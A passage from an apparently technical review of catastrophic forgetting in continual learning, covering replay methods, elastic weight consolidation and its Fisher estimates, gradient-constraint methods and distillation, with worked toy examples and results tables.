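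A policy that only maximizes plasticity therefore seeks out noise, even when it can learn nothing from it. Abel and colleagues theorize that a good continual learner must keep both plasticity and empowerment above critical thresholds, and Lucas and Precup present this as a new form of the stability-plasticity trade-off. Empowerment is an imperfect substitute for stability, because an agent can have a lot of control over its present surroundings after losing every skill it learned for earlier ones. The equation also only approximates the 2025 definition of plasticity, and some policies that scored equally well on it differed in total plasticity.

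### When tracking the current task is better

Whether an agent should forget depends on the stream it faces. In the one-weight example, the right answer is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, and the loss is half the squared error. This time the tasks alternate every T steps, and the learner cannot tell which one it faces. The best fixed weight is then 0.5, with a loss of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 at every step.

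A tracker keeps learning from the current data and lets the other task go. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves its error. Just after a switch the error is about 1, so the losses on successive examples, measured before each update, are 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 and so on. They add up to about 0.67 per switch. The tracker therefore beats the fixed weight if 0.67 / T is less than 0.125, which means stretches longer than about five steps. Exact averages, which allow for the weight not quite reaching the right answer in short stretches, are:

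| Steps per stretch | Tracker's loss per step | Fixed weight's loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.125 |

The usual tests would reverse the ranking of the two learners. At the end of any long stretch, the tracker has a loss of 0.5 on the previous task and almost none on the current one, so its average loss over both tasks is 0.25, twice that of the fixed weight. But when stretches last ten steps, its loss on the data it receives is only about half the fixed weight's.

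The break-even point depends on how quickly the learner relearns, and it rises to about eleven steps at a learning rate of 0.1. It also rises if the examples are noisy, because a fast learner fits the noise. If the right answers vary around 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.25, the tracker with a learning rate of 0.5 loses an extra 0.042 per step and needs stretches of about eight steps to break even. At a variance of 0.75, the extra loss is 0.125 and that tracker never breaks even, however long the stretches are.

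Tracking wins here because the alternative is a compromise that is wrong for both tasks. A learner that recognized the current task and kept a separate weight for each would avoid the compromise and save 0.67 per switch. If a task returns once every 1,000 steps, remembering it is worth about 0.00067 per step, and if it returns once every 100,000 steps, about 0.0000067. An agent with limited capacity should remember a task only if it has no better use for that capacity. So Kumar and colleagues can recommend forgetting even things that will recur, if they will not be useful until the far future.

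An agent makes mistakes while it relearns a skill. A delivery robot that has forgotten how to walk on ice may need only a few hundred steps to recover, but it could fall during some of them. When a condition is rare but errors in it have serious consequences, keeping the skill may be worthwhile even though relearning is fast. An agent that knows little about the future may also drop an ability it will need again, because it has seen no sign that the task will return.

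### When forgetting is a mistake

The tasks in the one-weight example contradict each other, so remembering one means doing worse on the other. Often, though, tasks are compatible. The two-weight model had a shared solution to both its tasks, but training on them in turn missed it at first, so the model had to relearn A when A returned. Relearning always involves some error, while the shared solution has none, so tracking the current task does worse than keeping the shared solution, however long each stretch lasts.

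Forgetting has no benefit in such cases, and a developer can look for them by training a network of the same size on all the tasks together. If it learns them all, as the addition network did with sums in mixed order, a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting that occurs when the tasks come in sequence.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same thing inside a single training run. In its parking simulation, agents first learned perpendicular parking and after 500,000 steps switched to diagonal parking at 25°. After the switch, two algorithms, PPO and Drama, improved at diagonal parking but got drastically worse at perpendicular parking. A third, SAC, trains on a large store of past experience. It kept parking well in perpendicular spaces until around step 1.25 million, after new data had begun to push the old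 examples out of its store.

While SAC's replay buffer held data from both tasks, the agent was in effect training on them jointly, and one network could do both. Its later decline therefore came from the missing data, at least for these two tasks. Less similar tasks might compete more, since the two kinds of parking are closely related and the experiment found signs that learning one helped with the other.

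Forgetting is also a mistake when the old conditions still occur. The tracker in the one-weight example only had to perform well on the task that was currently supplying its training data. In a factory, new data may come mostly from new products while the machines still make the old ones. If tasks A and B each account for half of production but all the new examples come from B, a tracker settles at a weight of 1, and its loss stays at 0.25 per step however long it trains on B, compared with 0.125 for the best fixed weight.

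*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines a case at Bosch. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to decide when a machine needs attention. Over five years Bosch introduced 25 product configurations, and earlier ones stayed in operation, so a model that learned only from the newest would get worse at predictions the factory still needed. This is an example of domain-incremental learning. Retraining on all the data is often infeasible because the machines produce too much of it to keep.

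The study combined continual learning methods with robust optimization, which chooses decisions that still work well when predictions are wrong. It compared them with plain fine-tuning, methods that adapt a model to a new domain, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. The continual learning methods predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the baselines. The comparison with separate models is informative because they forget nothing, but a shared model can also use what the configurations have in common.

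The Bosch result is a good argument for retention where old products stay on the line. It provides little evidence about streams in which old products disappear, and one company's savings on maintenance may not carry over to another.

Visual inspection poses a similar problem, because a system that learns to spot defects in a new component usually still has to inspect the earlier ones. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of inspection, tested continual learning strategies on several industrial datasets with the tasks in different orders. Performance depended on the structure of the task stream as well as the design of the detector. The public datasets reflect only some of the ways real production lines change over time, so a factory would need to test a method on a stream that resembles its own, including how long each old product stays in production.

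## Replaying old experience

If old conditions will return, a developer can protect the abilities they require by continuing to train the model on data from those conditions. Replay, also called rehearsal, does this by storing past examples in a replay buffer. At each training step, the learner combines a random sample from the buffer with the newest examples and takes a gradient step to reduce the average loss on this mixed batch. It may then add the new examples to the buffer.

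In the two-weight example, returning to A and B in turn halved the remaining error each round and brought the weights towards (1, 0), which solve both tasks. Replay alternates within every batch instead. Suppose the learner solves A at (0.5, 0.5), stores A's one example, and then trains on batches containing one copy of A and one of B, with a learning rate of 1:

| Step | w1 | w2 | Loss on A | Loss on B |
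|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.008 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Training on task B alone would have left task A with a loss of 0.125, but with replay, A's loss never exceeds 0.031. One stored example is enough here because task A has only one example.

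### Choosing what to store

A buffer of fixed size cannot hold an endless stream. Many reinforcement-learning agents keep only their most recent experience, which is why the SAC agent in the parking simulation lost its perpendicular parking once new data had pushed out the old. Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter described in 1985, instead keeps a uniform random sample of everything so far, without knowing how long the stream will be. With M places in the buffer, it works as follows:

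1. Store the first M examples.
2. When the Nth example arrives, with N greater than M, draw a random whole number from 1 to N.
3. If the number is M or less, put the new example in that place and delete the old one. Otherwise discard the new example.

Every example seen so far then has the same chance, M/N, of being in the buffer. If the buffer has 100 places, the 1,000th example enters with probability 100/1,000. An earlier example was in the buffer with probability 100/999 and stays with probability 999/1,000, so its chance of being there afterwards is also 100/1,000. After 900 examples of A and 100 of B, the buffer holds about 90 of A and 10 of B.

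Most examples in a long stream never enter the buffer. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) therefore add the current example to every batch drawn from the buffer, so that the network trains on each example at least once.

### The buffer as a forecast

Myopic updates leave out the loss on later data because the learner does not have that data yet. Replay uses old data in its place, assuming that the future will resemble the past. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, point out that if the rules that generate the stream stay fixed, training on uniform samples of everything so far eventually gives an unbiased gradient for the steady-state distribution. But uniform sampling takes in new data very slowly.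 After ten million examples, a batch of 100 would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the newest one. In practice, developers fix the share of old data in each batch, often at a quarter or a half, which brings back some of the bias towards the current task.

In the one-weight example, when task A supplies 90% of the data, the long-run loss has a minimum of 0.045 at a weight of 0.1. A learner without replay that has settled at 1 during a long stretch of B has a long-run loss of 0.45. If half of each batch in that stretch comes from a buffer that is 90% A, the learner settles at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, with a long-run loss of 0.146. This is about a third of the loss without replay but still more than three times the minimum.

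Replay can also do harm when the forecast is wrong. If the stream changes permanently so that B supplies 90% of the data, a learner that trains only on the old buffer stays at 0.1 and has an average loss of 0.365 per example. A myopic learner that has moved to 1 has an average loss of 0.05.

### Replay without stored examples

Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal in 1995 for cases where the old data are no longer available. Before training on new data, the method feeds random inputs to the network and records its outputs. It then mixes these input-output pairs into the new training data so the network keeps producing its old outputs for those inputs.

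Replaying random inputs may not preserve the old task. In the two-weight example, the model has weights of (0.5, 0.5) after learning A. If the random input is (2, 2), the model's output is 2, and the only weights that fit both this pair and task B are (1, 0), which still solve A. If the random input is (0, 1), the output is 0.5, and the only weights that fit both are (1, 0.5), the same weights with which the model forgot A earlier. This pair preserves the old model's behaviour, but on an input that has no bearing on A.

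Generative replay trains a second network, the generator, to produce inputs that resemble the old data. In deep generative replay, which Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, the old classifier labels the generated inputs, and a new classifier and generator learn from these and the new data. Meinert and colleagues note that the method avoids storing examples but requires generator capacity and training computation, and that how well it prevents forgetting depends on what the generated examples preserve of the old data. Each new generator learns partly from the previous one's output, so errors can accumulate.

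A language model can itself generate the old examples to replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a small model trained on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. In another run, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used the copy to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Mixing these examples into training eliminated the forgetting.

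The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chat assistant. When the researchers gave it only the marker that opens a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical abstract and Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalizing any change in its predicted probabilities on the generated text. The penalty almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge, and it worked as well on text from another model's pretraining data. However, ordinary next-word training on that borrowed text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model had to learn another new distribution.

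### Replay in reinforcement learning

Old experience is harder to reuse in reinforcement learning because it records the actions of an outdated policy. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a method called CLEAR, which trains on half new data and half data from the buffer. For each replayed step, CLEAR divides the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability. If the agent once chose an action with probability 0.5 and would now choose it with probability 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, and the recorded outcome counts for correspondingly less. CLEAR also penalizes the network when its action probabilities or value estimates on replayed experience move away from the recorded ones. It needs no information about when the task changes.

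Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, which came round in a repeating cycle. The scores are average rewards over the whole of training, so they fall if the agent has to relearn a task:

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
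| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Tasks in turn, with CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the penalties | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

One network could learn all three tasks when trained on them together, so the losses from training on them in turn were not due to the tasks being incompatible. CLEAR, which trains on both new and replayed data, recovered most of the lost performance. Training on replayed data alone prevented forgetting, but the network learned less. Standard CLEAR learned an added fourth task equally well at any point in the cycle. The replay-only version learned it worse the later it appeared, because the new task then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

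CLEAR's buffers held between 5 million and 450 million frames, and performance dropped at the smallest size. *ARROW*, the 2026 replay method mentioned earlier, stores only about 524,000 observations. Half of them are the latest experience, and the other half are a reservoir of 512-step chunks from the agent's whole history. Samples from both halves are used to train a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The agent's policy then learns entirely from sequences that the world model generates.

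On six Atari games in sequence, *ARROW* reduced forgetting nearly twentyfold compared with DreamerV3, the agent it builds on, whose buffer was the same total size but kept only recent experience. The reservoir slowed new learning, and DreamerV3 had better forward transfer and reached higher peaks on Frostbite and Seaquest. Shifting more of the memory to the reservoir tended to reduce both forgetting and forward transfer further, although the differences were modest compared with the variation between runs. A version of SAC also had a low forgetting score, but only because it had barely learned the games.

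### Choosing updates that agree

Since an update for one example helps another when the dot product of their gradients is positive, Riemer and colleagues tried to make positive dot products more common. For two examples i and j, their objective is to minimize

L_i + L_j − α × (g_i · g_j)

where L is the loss, g its gradient and α a positive constant. The last term rewards weights at which learning either example helps with the other. Optimizing it directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive to compute.

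Their method, meta-experience replay, approximates the objective with ordinary gradient steps. For each new example, it draws others from a reservoir buffer and takes one small step per example in turn. It then moves the weights only part of the way from where they started to where the steps ended. The method computes the second gradient after the first step has moved the weights, so that gradient is approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁, where α is the step size and H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the second example. If the order is random, the extra term on average pushes the weights toward increasing g₁ · g₂. The partial move at the end lets the method use steps large enough for this effect to matter without moving the weights as far.

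Riemer and colleagues checked that their method changed the gradients. On the benchmark with 20 tasks of rotated digits, the average dot product between the gradients of new and past examples was −1.652 with plain replay and +0.017 with their method. Their method's final accuracy over all tasks was 89.6% with a buffer of 5,120 examples, a quarter of the data, compared with 53.4% for training without a buffer. It was 82.1% with 500 stored examples and 77.4% with 200, which is one example per digit per task. The gains over plain replay were larger with smaller buffers.

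Abbes and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by moving the weights most of the way back to their earlier values once every 500 batches, which added negligible computation. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) each of English, French and German, in that order. With 25% replay and this step, the 6-billion-weight model averaged 76.8 on three benchmarks, compared with 72.6 for the same model trained on all three languages together. The benefit was inconsistent, and combining replay with this step gave no substantial average improvement in their 1-billion-weight model.

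### How much old data a language model needs

In experiments by Abbes and colleagues, a model with 560 million weights ended with a loss of about 3.3 across the three languages without replay and about 3.0 when old data made up half of every batch. With 25% replay, the loss was in between. For each new token, 25% replay takes 1.33 times as much computation as no replay, and 50% takes twice as much. Abbes and colleagues found that adding 25% replay was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but that going from 25% to 50% was not.

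Replaying a fixed share of old texts can waste computation on material the model has not forgotten. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects each batch by scoring old and new texts. An old text's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original pretrained model, which measures forgetting. A new text's score is its current loss minus its loss under a specialist model trained only on the new subject, which measures how much is left to learn. For example, an old text whose loss has risen from 1.9 to 2.1 scores 0.2. It ranks above a new legal text that scores 0.1 because its loss is 1.6 under the current model and 1.5 under the specialist. At each step, the method scores twice as many texts as it needs and trains on the higher-scoring half. Old texts all score zero at first, so the method replays them only once the model starts to forget.

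When a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model learned the same amount from legal texts under both methods, its loss on general text rose by 0.125 with a fixed replay share of 10% and by 0.071 with replay on demand. Its scores on ability tests dropped by an average of 6.7 points with the fixed share and 4.9 points with replay on demand. When the model trained on German, replay on demand settled at a share of about 24%. The model retained almost as much as it did with a fixed share of 32%, and it learned German better. With replay on demand, the developer does not have to find a good share by trial and error, but has to train the specialist first and score the extra texts at every step.

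The right amount of replay also depends on the new data. Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that fine-tuning on data far from the pretraining distribution caused more forgetting and benefited most from mixing in pretraining data. Replay can even improve learning of the new subject. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) replaced some fine-tuning steps with training on generic text, keeping the total number of steps constant. At the best share of generic text, the effect was like having 1.87 times as much data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code, which was mostly absent from the generic text.

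With a small buffer, accuracy falls gradually as replay becomes less frequent. *SuRe* (2025) trained a language model with a buffer of 300 examples and varied how often it replayed them. With random selection, final accuracy was 71.0% at one replayed example for every two new ones and 66.3% at one for every sixteen. The paper's best method, which favours examples to which the model assigns low probability, fell from 76.1% to 69.4% over the same range.

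When a network has no spare capacity, replay cannot let it learn new material without losing some of the old. *Forgetting in Language Models* compared two small models that had learned English and Spanish and then trained on more Spanish. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and could improve its Spanish without losing English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it lost some English with every gain in Spanish, even with a strong replay penalty. This may matter in practice, because developers who want models that are cheap to run train small ones on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights and a single new task, so they do not establish where the limit lies for large models.

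### Small buffers and perfect memory

A network can memorize the examples in a small buffer without keeping the general ability they represent. If it trains for 20,000 steps and replays nine examples per step from a buffer of 200, it draws from each slot about 900 times. Riemer and colleagues found that some widely used optimizers, such as Adam, overfitted small buffers more than plain gradient descent did. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that buffers of 1,000 examples caused lasting losses on harder image benchmarks because they did not represent the old tasks well enough.

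For large language models, disk space is cheap and the main expense of replay is computation. Hospital records or customer data, however, may be too sensitive to store. Generated replay avoids keeping the records, although a generator that has memorized a record may still reproduce it.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked how much a learner must store to be sure of forgetting nothing. They judge weights on each task by a pass-or-fail criterion, such as a loss below 0.01, so each task has a set of weights that pass. After each task in any sequence, an optimal learner must have weights that lie in the sets of all the tasks so far.

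In the two-weight example with a required loss of zero, the weights that solve A form the line w1 + w2 = 1, and those that solve B form the line w1 = 1. The lines meet only at (1, 0). After learning A, the learner is at (0.5, 0.5), but those weights also solve a different task, with input (0, 1) and target 0.5, whose line w2 = 0.5 meets B's at (1, 0.5). The current weights alone therefore don't determine which solution to B also solves the earlier task. The learner has to remember the whole line for A, which it can do compactly by storing A's example. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner needs such a perfect memory. Roughly, it must record all the weights that still solve every past task, treating weights as the same if no possible task could distinguish them.

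They also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The hard part is determining whether many sets of weights have a point in common. In linear models like this one, this only requires solving a system of equations, which is easy, but the sets for a neural network can have complicated shapes.

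Knoblauch and colleagues use the result to explain why methods that store or reconstruct old data tend to outperform those that only restrict changes to the weights. But it is a worst-case result that assumes nothing about how tasks relate to each other and requires the learner to pass every past task, including tasks that will never return. A learner that tries to maximize its future reward with limited memory does not have to meet that requirement.

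### The stability gap

Even full access to old data does not keep performance steady during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. They found that performance on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then recovered, which they named the stability gap. Earlier researchers had tested too rarely to see it. A system in use while it trains would make more mistakes during the drop, so the gap matters most where errors are dangerous.

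The two-weight example has a small stability gap. At (0.5, 0.5), A's loss is at its minimum, so A's gradient is zero and the first mixed batch changes the weights only to reduce B's loss. A's loss rises from 0 to 0.031, and the stored example affects the updates only after this rise. Smaller steps make the rise smaller but do not remove it. A path without any forgetting does exist, because every point on the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) solves A.

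Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same thing in agents that learned to balance a pole. The agents received four numbers describing the cart and the pole. The researchers created three tasks by rotating or reflecting these numbers differently for each, without changing the physics or the rewards. At each switch, the agents kept access to all earlier tasks, and every update used equal amounts of data from each. Averaged over 50 runs, the performance of all four algorithms on earlier tasks still dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully.

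Pusch and colleagues then tested weights along the straight line between those learned by the end of successive tasks. For the two versions of SAC, performance on the first task stayed close to its level at the ends of the line, although it had dropped markedly during training. For the other two algorithms, DQN and DDPG, performance dropped along the line as well.

Since the drop follows the switch, a more gradual switch should reduce it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) changes the weights on the old and new data gradually, and the temporary drop was substantially smaller than with an abrupt change. In the two-weight example, a first batch that gave A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 would raise A's loss to only 0.00125, but B would be learned more slowly at the start.

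## Limiting changes to weights and outputs

Replay needs old examples or a generator that can produce them. Another group of methods reduces forgetting by limiting how far the weights move, the direction of each update, or how much the network's outputs change during training on new data. Many of these methods need no old data once that training begins.

### Elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which ties each weight to its old value as if with a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that perform equally well, so that some solution to the new task probably lies close to the old one.

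The stiffness of the springs comes from Bayes' rule. Let w stand for the weights, and A and B for the data of two tasks. Then

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The term log p(B | w) is minus the loss on B, and log p(B) does not depend on the weights. Everything that A's data imply about the weights is therefore in p(w | A). This is the posterior distribution after task A, and it becomes the prior for task B. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on a, the weights at the end of training on A. This step is called the Laplace approximation. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so finding the most probable weights means minimizing

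L_B(w) + (λ/2) × [F₁(w₁ − a₁)² + F₂(w₂ − a₂)² + …]

with one term in the brackets for each weight. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. F is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's answers to old inputs depend on that weight. To calculate it, a program takes an old input and computes how steeply the log-probability of each possible answer changes with the weight. It squares these slopes and averages them, weighting each answer by the probability the network gives it, and then averages over the old inputs.

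Near a minimum, the Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss. The penalty therefore estimates the increase in task A's loss, ½ΔᵀH_AΔ, using only one curvature value per weight. The full matrix H_A would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

The two-weight example shows what the missing entries can cost. Every entry in A's table is 1, and EWC keeps only F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1, training on B starts at (0.5, 0.5) and minimizes

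½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w1 − 0.5)² + ½(w2 − 0.5)²

The minimum is (0.75, 0.5), where the loss is 0.031 on each task. With λ = 3, the loss is 0.008 on A and 0.070 on B. Lowering w2 would cancel the effect on A of raising w1, but the penalty grows when w2 falls, so no value of λ solves both tasks. With the full table, the penalty is ½(w1 + w2 − 1)², which depends only on the sum of the weights. The minimum is then (1, 0), which solves both tasks.

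Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits. They made each task by applying a different random shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. Plain gradient descent forgot the first task while learning the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC learned new tasks while retaining the old ones, and its error rate grew only modestly over a longer sequence. When the shuffling affected almost the whole image, the early layers used largely separate weights for different tasks, while the layers near the output still shared theirs. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and makes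 learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, which came up repeatedly in random order. Each game added at most 1 to the total score, for play at human level or better. Agents without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, and their total stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several games but scored lower than ten separately trained agents combined. The EWC penalty was one part of a larger system, which also had a replay buffer for each game, a few game-specific weights and a module that recognized which game was on.

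"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" investigated why EWC fell short by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher estimate does help identify important weights. But noise restricted to weights with no importance under the estimate did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. EWC therefore underestimated the importance of some weights.

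Other methods keep EWC's quadratic penalty but measure importance differently. Synaptic intelligence, which Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli proposed in 2017, measures it during training. At every step, it multiplies the change in each weight by minus the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which approximates how much the change reduced the loss. It adds up these amounts over the task and divides the total by the square of the distance the weight moved. In the two-weight example, training on A lowered the loss by 0.5. Each weight contributed 0.25 and moved 0.5, so its importance is 0.25 / 0.5² = 1. *Autoencoder-Based Incremental Class Learning without Retraining on Old Data* (2019) notes that this avoids the separate pass through the data that EWC needs after each task.

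Memory-aware synapses, from Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues in 2018, measures how much the network's output would change if a weight changed slightly. The calculation requires no correct answers, so a developer can run it on unlabelled data from the conditions in which the network is used. Both methods still give each weight a single number and would rate the two weights in the example equally, so they lead to the same kind of compromise as EWC.

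### Errors in the Fisher estimate

Published results for EWC also depend on how the programmer calculates the Fisher information, which the original paper did not specify. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions on Split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided into five tasks of two classes each, with the task known at test time:

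| How the program computes the Fisher information | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| All possible answers, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| All possible answers, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One answer per example, drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Only the correct answer (the "empirical" Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Only the correct answer, with gradients summed over 128 examples before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
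| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

The last version with a penalty is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It can miss important weights because it adds slopes before squaring them, so slopes of +1 and −1 cancel. The empirical Fisher underestimates how much weights matter to the old task, and does so more as the network gets better at that task. For example, if a network gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.99, the Fisher information for its score on that answer is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, but the empirical version gives 0.01² = 0.0001.

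A larger λ can correct the overall scale. On handwritten digits, all five versions reached about 99% accuracy at their best settings, but the best λ differed by orders of magnitude between versions. A researcher who copies λ from another paper may therefore badly underestimate EWC's accuracy. Van de Ven recommends doing the exact calculation on fewer examples when computation is limited, and the table supports this.

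Other estimates need less computation or keep more information. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses the running average of squared gradients that common optimizers already store. Both this substitute and the ordinary Fisher worked significantly better in EWC than a penalty that treated all weights the same. For models that generate images by removing noise, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a rank-1 table, which is made by multiplying every number in a single list by every number in the same list. A's table in the two-weight example has this form, with the list (1, 1), so a rank-1 estimate would recover the solution that the diagonal misses.

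The original EWC also counts early tasks more than once when there are more than two tasks, as Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2018. After every task it adds a new penalty centred on the current weights, which already reflect the earlier tasks. Suppose a model has one weight, and the best values for tasks A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1, each with a Fisher information of 1. The weight is 0 after A and, with A's penalty, 0.5 after B. Because 0.5 reflects both tasks, task C needs only a single penalty of strength 2 centred on 0.5. This takes the weight to 0.67, the best value for all three tasks together. The original method instead uses one penalty centred on 0 and another centred on 0.5, which counts A twice and leaves the weight at 0.5.

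Kirkpatrick et al. replied that their separate penalties were valid empirically. Huszár's version is closer to the Bayesian derivation and also needs less memory, because it stores one set of old weights and one running total of Fisher information however many tasks there are. Van de Ven used it for the comparison above. Neither version removes the errors of the diagonal approximation, and both restrict the weights more after each task. In the one-weight model, the tenth task can move the weight only a tenth of the way to the value that is best for that task. This is the right amount if all ten tasks will matter equally in future, but far too little if the first nine will never return.

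### Constraining the gradient

A weight penalty relies on an estimate of the old loss made when the old task ended. Gradient Episodic Memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017, stores some examples from each old task and uses them to measure the old loss again at every step. Before an update, it computes the new task's gradient and the gradient on each old task's stored examples. If the new gradient has a negative dot product with an old one, and would therefore raise that task's loss, the method replaces it with the closest gradient that has no negative dot product with any old one. Updates can still lower the loss on old tasks.

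With one old task, the corrected gradient is

g_B − [(g_B · g_A) / (g_A · g_A)] × g_A

In the two-weight example at (0.5, 0.5), A's gradient is zero, so the constraint allows any update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes w1 to 0.55 and raises A's loss to 0.00125. Now g_A is (0.05, 0.05) and g_B is (−0.45, 0), so their dot product is −0.0225. The corrected gradient is (−0.225, 0.225), which raises w1 and lowers w2 by the same amount. Every later step also keeps the weights' sum at 1.05, and training ends at (1, 0.05), where B's loss is zero and A's is still 0.00125.

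On the 20 tasks of rotated digits, this method was about as accurate as training on shuffled data from all tasks. But it is slow because each step needs an extra gradient for every old task. Later variants save time by comparing the new gradient with a single gradient, averaged over a sample of examples from all old tasks. This constraint can let one old task get worse if another improves enough.

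Orthogonal projection stores the directions of old inputs rather than examples. In a layer of weights, an old input x produces the same output after an update Δ if Δ · x = 0, so the method removes the part of every update that points along old inputs. In the two-weight example, B's gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (−0.5, 0). Its part along A's input (1, 1) is (−0.25, −0.25), which leaves (−0.25, 0.25). Training moves in a straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), which solves both tasks, and A's loss stays at zero throughout. In a deep network the same rule applies in each layer, because if no layer changes its response to old inputs, the next layer receives the same input as before.

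This protection leaves less room for learning new tasks. A layer with 1,000 inputs has only 1,000 independent directions. The two-weight model has two, and once it has learned A and B, their inputs cover both. Training on a third task could then change neither weight, even if that task mattered much more than B and contradicted it only slightly. Practical versions store only the directions that account for most of the variation in old inputs, which leaves more room for learning but allows some forgetting.

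### Keeping the old answers

Learning without Forgetting, by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, limits how much the network's outputs change. Before training on a new task, it runs the new task's inputs through the old network and records the outputs. It then trains the network to give the correct answers for the new task and, on the same inputs, to keep producing the recorded outputs for the old one. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The recorded outputs are full sets of probabilities, so they also reflect which classes the old network treats as similar.

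The method needs no old data, but it protects the network only on inputs like the new ones. In the two-weight example, the old model's output for B's input (1, 0) is 0.5, while the correct output is 1. If the two targets count equally, training ends with weights of (0.75, 0.5), the same compromise as with the diagonal penalty. Recording the old model's output for A's input instead would have led to (1, 0), but that would be replay.

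### Results in the three settings

How well these methods work depends heavily on the setting. *A Methodology-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports these accuracies for digits with shuffled pixels:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 81.0% | 77.9% | 18.4% |
| EWC with a single running penalty | 96.1% | 94.9% | 34.0% |
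| Synaptic intelligence | 94.0% | 96.3% | 28.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 68.8% | 73.2% | 23.1% |
| Training on all tasks together | 96.3% | 97.7% | 98.1% |

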